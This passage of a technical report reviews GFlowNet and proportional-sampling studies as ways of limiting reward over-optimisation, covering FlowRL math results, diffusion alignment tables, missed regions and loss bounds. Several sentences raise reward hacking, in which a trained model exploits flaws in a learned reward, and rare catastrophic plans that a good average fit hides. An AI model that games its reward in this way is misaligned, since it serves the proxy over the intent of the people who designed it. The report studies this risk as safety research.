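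FlowRL worked well as a way to train useful models. Across six math benchmarks, the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 48.4% accuracy with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO, and 38.3% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares answers within a group. The original model scored 22.7%. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 35.6% with FlowRL, about three points higher than with GRPO. But on problems from the AMC 2023 contest, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. Another language model rated the variety of solutions to two sets of contest problems and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score.

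Zhu and colleagues measured quality separately from the training reward, using benchmarks with problems outside the training set. But the benchmarks and the reward both check whether an answer is correct, so the proxy is very close to what the designers want. The experiment shows that proportional sampling can produce capable and varied models, but it gives little evidence about what happens when high-reward answers cause large harms that the reward doesn't measure.

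### Proportional sampling for images

A GFlowNet can lose variety even when its target is varied. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to rewrite prompts for an image generator. Their main reward combined the images' attractiveness with their relevance to the original prompt. The target again had the form D(x)exp(βR(x)), with a reference language model as D. As training continued, the prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet became increasingly alike, and a growing share of the neurons in the network that estimates flow became inactive.

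The researchers periodically reset the last layer of the flow network, trained repeatedly on high-reward prompts from earlier rounds, and gave the model feedback at every token instead of only at the end. With one reward function, average reward was 0.02 both with and without these changes, but the diversity score rose from 0.14 to 0.37, so average reward alone would not have revealed the failure. In another test, removing the repeated training on high-reward prompts cut average reward from 0.88 to 0.30. All these versions have the same target, so the differences between them come from training and not from the rule.

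Yun and colleagues also tried the prompts on four other image generators, but they scored quality only with the rewards they trained on. The results therefore can't show whether the model had learned to exploit flaws in those rewards.

In *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained the image generator itself. Their method also uses the reward's gradient, which shows how small changes to an image would affect its score. The target is the original generator's distribution multiplied by R^β. They compared several methods after 200 updates to Stable Diffusion, with a learned aesthetic score as the reward. In the table, higher diversity is better, and a lower distance means the images are closer to the original model's.

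| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | Distance from original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| Reinforcement learning (DDPO) | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| Direct maximization (DRaFT-LV) | 10.21 | 6.4 | 1,854 |
| GFlowNet, no reference model in target | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| GFlowNet, reference model in target | 7.20 | 19.4 | 1,065 |
| Gradient-informed GFlowNet, reference model in target | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |

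Direct maximization earned the highest score but lost most of the original variety. The gradient-informed GFlowNet stayed about as close to the original model as reinforcement learning did, with a higher score and slightly less variety.

The fourth and fifth rows are close to a direct test of anchoring because they differ mainly in whether the target includes the original model. The anchored version ended up farther from the original model on average, but its distance varied too much over three runs (a standard deviation of 587) for the comparison to be conclusive. With a different reward, the distances were 840 with the anchor and 866 without it. One likely reason for the lack of a clear effect is that both versions started from the original model and trained only briefly, and even a sampler with no anchor in its target stays near its starting point for a while.

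The size of β is another reason to be cautious about the word "anchored". Liu and colleagues treat the aesthetic score as the logarithm of the reward and test values of β from 5,000 to 10,000 for the gradient-informed method. If β = 5,000 is taken literally, an increase of 0.01 in the score multiplies an image's weight by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Sampling from the target would then be almost the same as maximizing the score, despite the reference model. Much of the remaining variety must come from stopping training well before the network reaches its target. The researchers also found that a higher β reduced variety and moved the images farther from the original model's.

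Their distance measure compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. It can detect when a generator's images no longer look like photographs, but it can't detect one unacceptable image in 100,000. The main experiments also measure quality only by the reward.

### Regions that training does not reach

A GFlowNet trained from scratch can miss large parts of its target. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. A network usually learns from plans it generates itself, so it soon fits the regions that are easy to reach. If only one training route in a million leads to a distant region, errors there contribute only a millionth of their size to the average loss. Training therefore does little to correct them, and the network keeps generating plans from the regions it already fits.

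One experiment used a grid of 31 by 31 cells. The sampler started at the center and took 30 steps, moving one cell or staying still at each step. It was meant to finish on each cell with probability proportional to that cell's reward. When the rewards formed two rings, a single GFlowNet learned the inner ring and missed the outer one. Making half of its training moves random barely helped.

They solve this by freezing the first network, estimating how much of each reward it has captured, and training another network on the remainder. The combined system picks a network with probability proportional to the total reward that network has learned, then samples from it. On the ring task, adding a second network reduced the average error from 0.0017 to 0.00026. If these are averages over the grid's 961 cells, as their size suggests, the total variation distance fell from about 0.82 to about 0.12.

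*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) uses a similar task with rings 3 and 12 cells from the center. The outer ring is four times as long, so it has about 80% of the total reward, but only about one in 400 random 30-step walks ends 12 or more cells from the center. A network that sampled the inner ring perfectly and never reached the outer one would have a total variation error of about 0.8.

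They also point out that a network could reduce its average loss either by correcting its errors or by avoiding the places where it makes them. Ordinary GFlowNet training leaves out the part of the gradient that would encourage this avoidance. Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, reverses that part for routes that currently get too little probability, so the network visits them more often. In the ring task, it reached an estimated total variation distance of 0.110, compared with 0.639 for ordinary trajectory balance. In a search for antimicrobial peptides, it found about 11,600 different sequences that a set of classifiers rated as likely to be active, compared with about 111 for ordinary training.

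These are large improvements in exploration, but 0.110 is still a large error for a safety limit. The probability of some set of cells can be wrong by 11 percentage points, even on a grid small enough to list every outcome. Nobody could calculate the corresponding distance for the 10^47 possible ten-word plans.

Missing a region can make a sampler safer or more dangerous than its target. Suppose ten regions have equal total rewards and one is catastrophic. An exact proportional sampler picks a catastrophic plan 10% of the time. A trained sampler that finds only two regions picks a catastrophic plan half the time if the catastrophic region is among them, and never if it isn't. Designers couldn't rely on the safer case even if they observed it, because further training or a better exploration method could lead the sampler to the catastrophic region.

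### How a good average fit can hide rare errors

Training loss is informative only about plans that training samples often enough. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that makes this precise. For trajectory balance, let E be the average squared error over the routes sampled in training, where a route's error is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the balance condition. Next, give each route a weight proportional to the disagreement between the network and the target about its probability, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Let K be the largest ratio between a route's weight and its probability of being sampled in training. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, their theorem gives

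δ ≤ ½ × √(K × E)

If the typical error is 2%, E is 0.0004. When training samples routes exactly in proportion to the disagreement, K is 1 and δ is at most 1%. If training instead samples some important route 10,000 times less often, the bound on δ rises to 100% and provides no information. If training never samples a route on which the network and the target disagree, K is infinite.

Even with uniformly good coverage, the guaranteed δ would fall slowly with training. Hu and colleagues show that in that case, under standard smoothness assumptions, the expected loss falls in proportion to 1/T after T training steps, down to a floor set by what the network can represent. The guaranteed δ therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T at best. Reducing it from 1% to 0.001% would take about a million times as many steps, and more training couldn't lower the floor.

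A serious error on rare plans can barely change the average squared error. Suppose catastrophic plans should have a total probability of one in 100,000, but the network gives them one in 10,000. If training uses the network's own samples and each plan has one route, this tenfold error adds (log 10)² × 0.0001, or about 0.0005, to the average. An ordinary error of 5% on all the other plans adds 0.0025, about five times as much. A developer who saw a total of 0.003 would have no reason to suspect that catastrophic plans were ten times too likely.

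Larger overestimates are easier to notice. If the network gave catastrophic plans a probability of 1%, those plans would add almost 0.5 to the average squared error, and the network would generate them often enough for training to correct the mistake.

### No direct comparison on rare failures

None of the studies described here compared a quantilizer with a proportional sampler on rare, severe failures. Carey's experiments included no proportional sampler, and the GFlowNet experiments included no quantilizer. The experiments measured average reward, accuracy, variety or closeness to a target, and none estimated how often a system produced an unacceptable outcome.

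Such a test would need many more samples than these experiments used. In the worked example, at an average reward of 4.7, the quantilizer would produce about nine catastrophes in a million draws and the anchored sampler D·R³ about 75, a clear difference. In 10,000 draws, the expected numbers would be 0.09 and 0.75, so both rules might well produce none.

A simulation could make this practical if a program can recognize the failure, as Carey's code does when the pinball is stuck between the bumpers. Researchers would need to give both rules the same D and compare them at equal average reward. They would also need to vary the number of catastrophic plans and the rewards those plans earn, since the rules respond differently to each. Running the exact rules alongside the trained networks would show how many failures come from the rule and how many from training.
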